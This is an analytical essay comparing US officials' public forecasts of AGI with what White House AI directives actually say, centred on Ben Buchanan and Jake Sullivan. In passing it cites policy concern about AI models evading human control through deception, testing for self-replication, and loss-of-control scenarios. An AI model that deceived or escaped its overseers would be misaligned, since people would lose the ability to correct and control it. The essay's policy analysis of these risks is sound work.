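# What officials say about the arrival of AGI and what government documents say

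## What is being compared, and what counts as a gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a human. Several senior officials in the United States, the European Union and Britain have said, mostly in interviews after leaving office, that AI of roughly this kind may arrive within a few years. Their governments' published strategies and directives give no such timeline and often avoid the term. The best-known of these interviews is New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, in which the journalist Ezra Klein spoke to Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. The title suggests that the government knew something it had kept out of its own documents. Whether that is fair depends on which statements and documents are compared, and on whether the speakers and drafters had the same kind of AI in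 mind.

### What people mean by AGI and its neighbours

Speakers set different thresholds for AGI. Klein describes a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", which is a higher threshold than matching them. Others mean software that can do the job of a competent remote worker. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It is AI whose effects on the economy, society or security are comparable to those of an industrial revolution, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. It could come before AGI, if narrower systems are enough to produce those effects, or long after, if firms and ministries are slow to use what the laboratories build.

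Suppose one adviser says "AGI by 2028" and another says "not before 2040". The first means software that can do a remote analyst's job, while the second means AI that has remade the economy as electricity did. If asked when software will be able to do the analyst's job, both may well say 2028. If they disagree, it is about how fast institutions change, which is hard to see because they use "AGI" to mean different things.

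Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as the stage after AGI, when machines surpass human intellect in every domain. In Washington the word has acquired at least two other meanings. In September 2026 members of Congress introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that they define it as AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could act in ways that wipe out humanity or strip it of power. The second part of that definition could cover a system with quite uneven abilities. A few days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating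 era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as a US statute already defines "artificial intelligence", which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set. That would seem to include a spam filter. Written as two words in quotation marks, "super intelligence" therefore refers here to the administration's name for AI in general, and an official's use of it is not in itself a prediction.

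Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term names no fixed level of ability. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, defines it this way, as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. A promise to test frontier models therefore applies however capable they become, and it doesn't show how capable the drafters expected them to become. Trump's replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), uses the term "frontier models" without defining it. The House bill instead sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a number that a new cabinet secretary would adjust each year.

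A timeline is a belief about when a stated capability will arrive, ideally with a probability. Officials who discuss timelines sometimes refer to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research, with a Chinese rival some months behind, and AI systems surpass all humans at all tasks during 2027. The story then branches into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

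A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A person can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it.

### What governments write

American executive orders usually go through clearance, in which agencies approve or change a text before the government publishes it. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the usual procedure, which John F. Kennedy established in 1962. An official writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the agencies for the president, sends it to the other agencies concerned. Disagreements over wording commonly lead to at least three drafts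 and three rounds of comment. Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal, the White House staff secretary sends it to the president with a memo on any remaining disagreements, and the president decides whether to sign. Presidents seldom take part in the agencies' negotiations over wording. They can also ignore the whole procedure without legal consequence, and have done so for important orders. Dean Ball's part in drafting the 2025 AI Action Plan shows clearance in practice.

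A signed order has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president. It mainly directs government agencies, and a later president can generally revoke it. An order may do little. For example, the order on "super intelligence" governs the words agencies use, but as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, it changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and sets no penalty.

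Like an executive order, a national security memorandum is an instruction from the president, and Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that the different title makes no substantive difference to its legal effect. The two differ in secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) quotes a veteran congressional researcher as saying that an executive order must almost always appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to have legal effect, but that a directive need not, so it can be "born classified" and go only to selected readers. A memorandum is no more durable than an order. Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024, and Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

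Some memoranda have a public part and a classified annex, and the same president approves both. Biden's annex assigned tasks to agencies, and he required them to report on those tasks. Trump ordered a new annex within 90 days of his own memorandum. Outsiders cannot read the annexes, so they cannot know what, if anything, either administration wrote in them about AGI.

Regulations bind people outside government too. In the United States, an agency writes a regulation under power given by Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A court can set the regulation aside if the agency skips a required step or exceeds the statute. Richards notes that the president's own actions are not directly open to review under the law that governs agency procedure. In the European Union, a regulation is itself legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments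 ordinarily adopt together and which applies directly in every member state.

A strategy or action plan has the approval of a government's leadership but by itself binds nobody. Bullock (2025) made this point in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* on the day the Trump administration published its plan, writing that the value of the plan's policy recommendations would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did with them. A plan also promotes the administration, so its drafters may be as careful with language about AGI as they would be in a rule, even though nobody can enforce the plan.

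### What officials say aloud

Of the statements officials make, speeches given in office are closest to the documents. On the morning the White House released NSM-25, national security adviser Jake Sullivan outlined its three lines of effort (DLA Piper, 2024). An official giving such a speech speaks for the administration, usually from a text others helped write, so it would be odd to treat every sentence as a personal forecast.

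Officials give exit interviews in their last days in the job, when they are summing up their record and probably defending it. In a post-office interview, months or years later, they can speak more freely because nobody in government has to approve their opinions, although they must still protect classified information. But former officials still have personal interests. Some have new employers, and most would like to be remembered as having foreseen what happened.

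There are also private remarks that reach the public through someone else, such as those in Klein's introduction to the Buchanan episode. Klein reported that people had been calling him for a couple of months to tell him that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. He listed them as laboratory staff, researchers who follow the laboratories' work, and former White House officials, but he named only Buchanan there. A reader cannot tell whether the former officials gave the same date as the laboratory staff, or how sure any of them were.

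Remarks also change when other people report them. Klein wrote of a system that beats humans at almost any cognitive task, in "just a couple of years". In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy Lee summarized the same interview by saying Buchanan believes transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade. Lee's version describes a different capability and gives a looser date, and we need Buchanan's own words to tell which version is closer to what he said.

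Outsiders know officials' private beliefs almost entirely through later interviews and second-hand reports. This seriously limits any claim about what a government "really thought". An adviser who explains in 2025 what he believed in 2024 has since seen a year of new models, which may have changed both his opinion and his memory of what it used to be.

### Four questions for every pair of statements

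Here, a gap is a difference between spoken and written statements on at least one of four points: which capability, by when, how likely, and what action follows. In an invented example, a former minister tells an interviewer, "By 2029 we will probably have systems that can do any desk job in my old ministry, and nobody was planning for that." The strategy her ministry published while she ran it includes the sentence, "Frontier AI may significantly affect public services in the near future, and departments shall review their workforce plans every year."

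| Question | The former minister | The strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Any desk job in the ministry | "Frontier AI", with no level of ability |
| By when? | 2029 | "The near future" |
| How likely? | "Probably", so above 50% | "May" |
| What action follows? | None named; a complaint about planning | A yearly review of workforce plans |

The minister is more definite on the first three points. The strategy is more definite on the fourth, since it gives somebody a job to do, so her complaint that nobody was planning looks a little unfair. The two sentences are consistent, because she could have signed the strategy and believed all of it while holding the timeline she later described. In most of the interesting cases, the spoken version is likewise more specific than the written one, and the question is why the document left out the extra detail.

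Real documents are similar to the invented one. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet on NSM-25, describes the whole memorandum as resting on the premise that frontier advances will matter for national security "in the near future". The Trump administration's 2025 plan, as quoted by Bullock, uses the same phrase when discussing the possibility that the most powerful systems will pose new security risks. The phrase indicates timing but gives no date, so it is neither silence nor a forecast. NSM-25 comes closest to explaining the lack of a date. It expects progress to continue but doesn't say how fast, stating that "predicting technological change with certainty is impossible" and that the forces behind recent progress showed little sign of weakening.

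Probability needs the most care of the four because speakers often leave it out. "We should be ready for AGI by 2029" may mean that the speaker thinks AGI will probably have arrived by then. It may also be a planning assumption, meaning that policy should be able to withstand that possibility even if another outcome is more likely. Someone who gives AGI by 2029 a one-in-five chance can sincerely say the same sentence.

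### How comparisons go wrong

The easiest mistake is to quote only an official's boldest remark. Officials give many long interviews, and people usually repeat the remark with the nearest date. If the invented minister had told another interviewer that AGI might take fifteen years, a fair account of her timeline would include both answers. If it included only one, part of the gap would come from the choice of quotation.

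A difference between one official's statements and a document that many people wrote can have several causes. Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Richards observes that such presidential directives often go through extensive review before signature. If Buchanan held a view that is missing from the memorandum, he may have kept it back, argued for it and lost, or thought it didn't belong in a directive to agencies. Where the evidence allows, a better test compares an official's statements with a text that he or she drafted or signed, as close as possible to the same date.

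A government document's silence about AGI doesn't show whether its author expects AGI. Trump's NSPM-11 doesn't mention AGI or give a date for any capability. In it, he ordered a yearly review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, citing AI's "rapidly evolving" capabilities, and told national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have written all of that, and so could someone who thinks the idea is nonsense. Showing that the omission reflects disbelief would require further evidence, such as an earlier draft with the term struck out or a participant's account of why it was never included.

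## Ben Buchanan and the Biden administration's AI directives

Before he became Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan was a professor who studied how rival states misread each other. In government he worked on AI and national security, which included flying to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. After the administration ended, many of its former members contacted Ezra Klein to tell him about the great work they had done, but Buchanan called to warn him about what was coming. New York Times Opinion released Klein's interview with Buchanan on March 4, 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left office.

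### What Buchanan told Klein

Buchanan said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He didn't love the term AGI, but he thought it would apply to them in "the next couple of years", "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which ends in January 2029.

He then took some of this back. He said the canonical definition of AGI is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, and he didn't know that "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He did expect something like it, with remarkable breadth, that could exceed humans in some cases, more or less regardless of the subject. When Klein suggested systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed, but added "or key parts of" those jobs.

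Taken literally, Buchanan's opening answer means that AGI will probably arrive by January 2029, but the definition he gave a moment later allows that it may not. He was most likely using "AGI" loosely for something slightly less capable, which would also explain why he dislikes the term. Klein's introduction therefore gets the date about right but overstates the capability, since Buchanan never forecast a system that beats humans at almost everything. Timothy Lee's phrase, "transformative AI", is a safer description of the capability. Buchanan himself at one point said "AGI or transformative AI", as if the difference didn't matter much to him.

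Buchanan's main evidence was that, in a job with no commercial stake in AI, he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He didn't say which trends. When Klein asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had just unsettled the American stock market, Buchanan answered that its engineers were talented but still short of chips. He saw no sign of a break in the scaling laws, the regular improvements that models show as developers train them with more computing power and data. He also cited new research tools, including Google's "co-scientist" and a biology model from Nvidia and the Arc Institute, as evidence that AI was already driving scientific breakthroughs. The most concrete example came from Klein, who had asked OpenAI's Deep Research for a report on American constitutional politics. In minutes he got one at least as good as the median report his own research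 teams could produce in days.

None of this is secret or quantified. Buchanan said the government understood most of the revolutionary technologies of the past century because the Pentagon had paid for them. Private companies paid for AI, he said, so by default the government lacks that understanding.

This also affects how much Buchanan's opinion adds to the laboratories' own. Klein stressed that Buchanan didn't work for an AI company, and described the people who had been contacting Klein himself as independent of each other. Many of them had once expected AGI in five to fifteen years and now expected it in two or three, because of the products they were releasing and what they saw at work. But Buchanan said the laboratories had been giving the White House the same message. They rarely lobbied him for particular policies and mostly told him to get ready because this was coming much sooner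 than he thought. If officials got their timelines partly from the laboratories, the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Buchanan may well have checked the companies' claims against his trend lines, which would give his agreement some weight, but he didn't explain how.

### What Biden signed

Buchanan spoke of the administration's AI directives as his team's work, so it seems fair to compare his forecast with them. Three matter here.

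The earliest directive is an executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. He wrote in it that the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead. The order's most forward-looking passage defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example suggests that the White House saw AI as more than a better autocomplete.

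Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, including the results of any tests for self-replication. Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

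Biden also told the Energy Department to build tests that can assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". In practice, this means extending the current trend a little way and testing for the capabilities it predicts. Buchanan reasoned from trends in the same way with Klein, but the directive doesn't include his view of where the trend leads.

The October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, contains more of the reasoning. It lists four drivers of recent progress: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training data sets. It concludes that, with these drivers still at work, AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This conclusion is much weaker than Buchanan's, though the premises could be his own.

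The tests it called for are more revealing than its predictions. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek companies' voluntary cooperation in testing at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could autonomously carry out malicious behavior or automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. The second check suggests that officials thought AI might soon do some AI research, although they could have ordered it as a precaution against something they considered unlikely. The story in *AI 2027* also begins with AI doing some AI research.

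The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) is the directive closest in time to the interview. Biden signed it on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office and seven weeks before the episode came out. In it, he wrote about keeping adversaries from using "powerful future systems" and about further work to manage risks from "the powerful capabilities that future frontier AI may possess".

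This order does contain a date. It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to identify, if possible, at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build and run a frontier AI data center by the end of 2027, with the aim of finishing the permitting by the end of 2025. The 2027 date is a construction target, and it doesn't show that the order relied on Buchanan's forecast, even though it falls inside his window. Someone who expected only that demand for computing would keep growing quickly, and that China would build if America didn't, would have wanted the data centers just as soon.

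| | Which capability? | By when? | How likely? | What action follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Something like AGI, able to do at least key parts of demanding jobs | "The next couple of years", or by January 2029 | "Quite likely" | Get government and society ready, with few specifics |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Models that pose serious security risks, including by evading human control | "Near-term" | No estimate | Companies report their training plans and test results |
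| NSM-25, October 2024 | "More powerful and general-purpose" AI | "Near-future" | "May" | Voluntary safety tests; tasks and deadlines for agencies |
| Infrastructure order, January 2025 | "Powerful future systems" | None for AI; end of 2027 for data centers | "May" | Find sites and speed up permits |

By January 2025, the president had said in three directives that AI was advancing fast, that it might escape human control or help people build weapons, and that it needed a great deal of electricity. None of the directives mentioned that his top AI adviser considered something close to AGI quite likely within four years.

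It is harder to say when Buchanan came to think so. He told Klein that he saw the clear trend lines while in the White House. When they discussed jobs, he said the trend was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024. So the infrastructure order very probably left out something he already believed, but he may have been less sure at the time of the 2023 order.

### Whether the plans matched the forecast

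Klein kept returning to how modest the plans were compared with the claims about AI. He complained that people who work on AI policy tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive in two or three years, but "things get a little hazy" when he asks what to do about it. The Biden administration had done very little to hold the technology back, and Buchanan didn't really dispute this. He said that the duty to share safety test results was the closest his colleagues had come to regulation, and that some chief executives estimated it took one day of an employee's work.

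Buchanan had the most trouble with questions about jobs. Klein imagined new firms in which one person oversees seven AI systems, and a tripling of unemployment among marketing graduates, and asked what the White House had come up with in response. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but knew that the question wouldn't arise during Biden's term and that any serious response would need Congress, which was "just not in the cards at all". He said it had been more of an intellectual exercise than a policy exercise. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and Buchanan conceded that this was fair.

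In the 2023 order, Biden promised to adapt job training and education for the age of AI. Buchanan told Klein that retraining was one of "the usual stock answers" and that he shared Klein's doubts about it. So the administration's own AI adviser found its published answer on jobs unconvincing. This isn't a flat contradiction, because someone can support job training and still think it won't be enough.

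Buchanan generally defended the administration's approach by arguing that a person can "draw the lines on the graph" and see a transformative technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 and 2028. He said a government should understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He considered chip export controls a clear exception, worth imposing early because they would buy time. Otherwise, he said, "we were building a foundation" for something that wasn't going to arrive while they were in office. The next administration would have to decide how to treat models released for anyone to download and modify, whether to make voluntary testing mandatory, and which safeguards on military AI to keep.

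Buchanan is surely right that someone can be confident about the timing and unsure about the policy. The dates of the later directives also support his answer, because in practice they left most of the work to the next administration. Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the 2024 election and 88 days before his term ended. Of the many deadlines in its public text, only those of 30 and 45 days fell while he was president. The 90-day tasks, such as a review of visa processing for skilled workers, came due two days into Trump's term. Biden signed the infrastructure order less than a week before leaving office.

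The argument works much less well for 2023. When Biden signed that year's order he was running for re-election, and a second term would have lasted until January 2029, the period in which Buchanan expects something like AGI. Anyone in the White House who already held that timeline had to consider that Biden might still be president when the systems arrived. The need for Congress explains why there was no new law, but not why nobody had written a set of options for severe job losses. That would have taken a few people a few months, and it would have been useful to any successor.

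The foundation argument also doesn't explain why officials left the forecast out, though it does give a reason for doing little. If anything, officials who are handing over a foundation have more reason than most to write down what they think it will have to support. Klein didn't ask Buchanan about this.

All three directives have since been revoked or replaced. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, so the reporting duty was gone before the interview. The other two directives were still in force then. Trump replaced the infrastructure order that July, but the new order, which appears in Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is also meant to get data centers built quickly. A new memorandum replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security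 Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration dismissed NSM-25 as outdated and full of "ideological mandates". Buchanan couldn't have known in March 2025 what would happen to the two remaining directives, but anyone drafting presidential directives in an election year knows how easily the next president can undo them.

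### The critics

In Understanding AI, Lee, who once worked for Klein, asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously, as lots of people want them to. He wrote under a headline saying that nobody knows what to do about it. Buchanan would probably agree, since he told Klein that he shared the dissatisfaction with the available answers. The forecast could still be right even if nobody has a good response to it, but Lee's point makes its omission from NSM-25 matter less. If Biden had written in NSM-25 that near-AGI was quite likely by 2029, the agencies would still have had no instructions for dealing with it.

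Other critics doubted the forecast itself. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of the industry's claims, objected that Klein declared AGI to be more or less imminent "with too much certainty", though he agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes. His objection applies more to Klein's introduction than to Buchanan, who qualified his own prediction within a few sentences of making it.

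The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes the more political objection that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment and lends the whole enterprise "a veneer of inevitability". The institute argues that this gives governments an excuse to neglect what current AI is already doing to people. It cites the Buchanan interview as evidence that the US government acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

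Some of this matches what Buchanan said. He said the closest the laboratories came to a concrete request was asking for a lot of energy, and 15 months after the 2023 order Biden signed another that offered them federal land and faster permits. Buchanan also set the jobs question aside partly because it belonged to the future. Other parts of the record fit less well. The reporting requirement surprised the laboratories, and not all of them were happy about it. In the infrastructure order, Biden insisted that companies pay for the infrastructure they needed. The 2023 order also covers fraud, discrimination, privacy and worker surveillance at length, and these are the kind of present harms that talk of AGI supposedly crowds out.

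The survey is fair evidence against the idea that the experts agreed with the people who called Klein. But it dates from early 2025, and its question was about AGI itself. A researcher could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect the less capable system that Buchanan described.

The institute somewhat loosely cites Klein for the sentiment that AGI will require taking the government apart and rebuilding it, in connection with DOGE, the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk. Klein did report hearing this around Washington. But he and Buchanan both said they didn't believe it was the motive for DOGE, though they agreed that the government is too slow.

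In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the episode on the forum LessWrong, one commenter bluntly rejected the title's claim, writing, "Well, clearly it doesn't." The commenter argued that a government that believed the laboratories would be rushing to nationalize or ban them before they overturned the balance of power. Though very skeptical of the laboratories' claims, the commenter thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action. On this view, the government's weak response shows that officials never understood the implications of what they said they believed.

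The commenter's test of sincerity is reasonable, but it assumes a belief Buchanan didn't state. He forecast systems that could do key parts of demanding jobs, while the commenter is talking about superintelligence that could overthrow a state. Even people who expect the same thing draw opposite conclusions from it. Buchanan favored a policy other than nationalization, which was to slow China with the chip controls and use the resulting lead to work on safety.

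Klein also played a clip of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser. Andreessen said senior White House staff told him in May 2024 that in a second Biden term the government would confine AI to two or three large companies, which it would directly control. If he is right, some officials had private plans nearly as large as the forecast, and their statements differed from the documents on much more than dates. Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once, remembered discussing startups and competitiveness. He pointed to the administration's record, including a long section on competition in the 2023 order. Andreessen's account is disputed, but it raises the possibility that the three directives don't cover everything the administration intended.

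Only a weaker version of the forum argument is still defensible, and it is close to Klein's complaint. An administration whose senior people expected this much should at least have done the things that took little effort, such as thinking through mass job losses.

Another commenter in the same thread objected to the title, writing that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything much more complicated than a few headlines, although particular people and teams inside it may understand AI well. That seems right, and it applies even within a single White House. Buchanan spoke for himself about what he expected, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has stated the point more weakly, as a planning assumption.

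## Jake Sullivan and near-term AGI as a planning assumption

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser for all four years of Biden's term, and for most of that time AI was a fairly small part of his job. He spoke publicly about its future while in office and has kept doing so since. We can therefore check his later account of what he believed in government against what he said at the time, whereas for Buchanan we mostly have a later account.

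### What Sullivan said in office

Sullivan presented NSM-25 at the National Defense University on October 24, 2024, the day the White House released it (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He said that over four years he had asked laboratory chiefs, entrepreneurs, researchers and civil society advocates what to expect next, and that their answers lay along a spectrum. At one end, experts thought AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". At the other, experts thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that putting existing AI to use would matter most for the foreseeable future.

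Sullivan called this degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and didn't say which end he was closer to. He concluded that the government had to be ready for "the entire spectrum of possibilities" in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. He also cited the uncertainty as a reason to keep updating the rules the White House published alongside the memorandum on how national security agencies use AI.

While presenting NSM-25, Sullivan publicly said that one of the biggest technological shifts in history might come before 2030, a date the memorandum does not include. He qualified the claim heavily, attributed it to "some experts", and did not call the shift AGI. Still, the speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government kept short timelines to itself.

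Three days before he left office in January 2025, Sullivan phoned Axios to warn about AI. The most dramatic lines in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* are the reporters' paraphrases, including the claim that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe, and the phrase "God-like powers". Sullivan's quoted words are milder. He said that if America got AI wrong, the results could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", with lethal weapons in many more hands, mass disruption of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation. He added, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

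Sullivan sounded more alarmed about the stakes than he had in October, but no more definite about timing. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, "the next few years" refers to when governments and companies will make the important decisions, and AGI could arrive during those years or well after them.

### The interview with Nathan Labenz

Sullivan gave his fullest answer on timing in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The 80,000 Hours podcast, which later rebroadcast the interview, dates it to August, about a week after the Trump administration published its 2025 action plan. Sullivan was by then a professor at Harvard.

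Labenz asked how "AGI-pilled" he was, slang for believing that AGI is near and should guide decisions. Sullivan replied that "transformative, powerful AI" might come in the next couple of years and that he had taken this very seriously in office. He said governments have to make policy on the basis that it is "a distinct possibility". But he said it was neither inevitable nor certain by 2027, 2028 "or even 2030", because "super smart people" disagree about it. He described his position as a "planning assumption that this is distinctly possible", and he ranked the issue among the most urgent in national security.

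Sullivan called transformative AI by 2030 a distinct possibility but not a certainty, which is consistent with giving it a 10% chance or a 90% chance. He may agree with Buchanan's "quite likely" or think it far too high. His "No" rejected only certainty, which few people claim, though some listeners will have heard it as skepticism. He was also imprecise about the capability, moving within one answer from "transformative, powerful AI" to "AGI or powerful AI or even ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

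The way he gathered opinions helps to explain why he wouldn't choose. In government he met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories, as well as investors, academics and technologists skeptical of AI. He said he had shared *AI 2027* "extremely broadly", and he phoned people to ask, "how right is this?" Many technologists told him the scenario was totally credible, while others found it less so. He told Labenz he wasn't denying that AGI could come in 2027. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, so it can't have influenced NSM-25, and his reaction to it is evidence only of what he thought after he left government.

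His claim that he took the possibility seriously in office has better support. He made nearly the same argument in his October 2024 speech, so it isn't hindsight. He said then that some experts expected fast progress and others slow, and that the government had to prepare for both. His emphasis changed slightly in 2025, when he no longer just reported fast progress as the view of some experts but said himself that AGI might be only a couple of years away and that policy should be based on that possibility.

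Sullivan was much less willing to discuss the most extreme outcomes. He sorts AI issues into four "buckets": security, economics, society and existential questions. For the first three, he wants officials to list concrete risks and opportunities and to act wherever government action would help. He described the fourth as the "robot apocalypse" or superintelligence leading to nirvana, and found it "too imponderable at the moment".

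When Labenz said that he probably took existential risk more seriously than Sullivan did, Sullivan answered that he did take it seriously but felt "less equipped" to say what to do about it than about cyberattacks in 2025 or people who lose their jobs. He argued that a government that works through these nearer problems will build "muscles" for dealing with existential ones.

Labenz objected that this seems to depend on having enough time. Sullivan said it would hold even if *AI 2027* turned out to be right, because detailed work on particular risks would leave the country with better policy tools and better contacts between Washington and the technologists. He is partly right, because testing a model for dangerous cyber abilities and testing whether it might escape human control both take skilled people and access to the model. But better social insurance does nothing to keep a model under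 human control, and if that problem is two years away, it matters a lot which one officials work on first. Sullivan's approach is also an odd way to use a planning assumption, because the outcomes with the largest losses get the least planning.

Labenz makes a related complaint in his introduction to the episode, that the usual policy tools have little to offer in the most extreme cases, when good leadership might matter most. He also reports that Sullivan told him after the recording that people who worry about AI safety should describe their worst scenarios in as much concrete detail as they can, so that those in power have clear threats to plan against. Sullivan seems to have lacked a plan more than he lacked belief in near-term AGI, and Buchanan gave the same impression when Klein pressed him.

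### How a planning assumption differs from a forecast

A forecaster says what will happen, by when and how likely it is, and others can score the forecast after that date. A planner making an assumption is only choosing what a policy should be able to withstand. A hospital can buy a generator without predicting a power cut, and the purchase wasn't necessarily a mistake if the power stays on all year.

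As a hypothetical example, suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within four years. For 10 units now, they can fund a precaution, such as a permanent team that tests and secures the most capable models. If AGI arrives, the team will prevent a loss of 100 units. Its expected benefit is 20% of 100, or 20 units, which is twice its cost. With the same cost and potential loss, the team is worth funding at any probability above 10%.

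| Chance of AGI within four years | Expected benefit | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 10 | 50 |

An official who sees a 20% chance of AGI within four years and a colleague who sees a 60% chance should both want the team. They disagree about whether AGI will probably arrive by then, but their instruction to the agencies would be the same. It therefore makes sense to write the instruction and leave out the forecast, and the omission need not mean that anyone is hiding anything.

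This works only when the precaution costs little. If it costs 40, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%, so the two officials disagree about what to do and have to discuss the odds. If the team costs 10 but prevents only half the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and the first official has no reason to prefer either choice. Timing also matters when a precaution is slow to put in place. A team that takes six years to build won't help if AGI arrives in four, however likely that is.

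The odds of near-term AGI hardly matter to Sullivan's view of data centers in the Persian Gulf. Labenz suggested that someone who took superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 seriously might be especially worried about a giant data center in Saudi Arabia, outside American control. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that companies should carry out their most advanced training runs in the United States. But he had already argued for limiting chip sales to the region, on the more ordinary ground that America shouldn't replace its old dependence on Middle Eastern oil with dependence on Middle Eastern computing power. If that reason is good enough by itself, the limit is worth having even if there is no chance of near-term AGI. It would then be almost impossible to tell afterwards whether AGI had influenced the policy.

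### Eight worlds and no favorite

In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, developed the assumption into a method. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that strategy should allow for several possible futures. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or hit limits for an extended period, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

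In the first world, superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard, and China is racing. Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, and perhaps an agreement with China to limit development to give both countries' safety work time to catch up. In the eighth world, AI resembles many earlier technologies, and countries compete mainly over whose systems the rest of the world adopts.

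Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test every major policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, while intelligence agencies watched for signs of movement between them and updated the odds. Sullivan and Feldman don't choose a world themselves or give odds for any of them, writing that "Washington does not need another prediction about the AI age." That is reasonable advice for people who are too sure of themselves, but their method starts with a prediction of which world is most likely. A new Manhattan Project would also be extremely expensive, so the case for it depends heavily on the odds.

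Superintelligence is achievable in four of the eight worlds, and the article discusses loss of human control at some length. Five months earlier, Sullivan had set such questions aside as imponderable. This is probably the biggest change in his public position. He now treats these possibilities as worth planning for, though he still hasn't said how likely they are.

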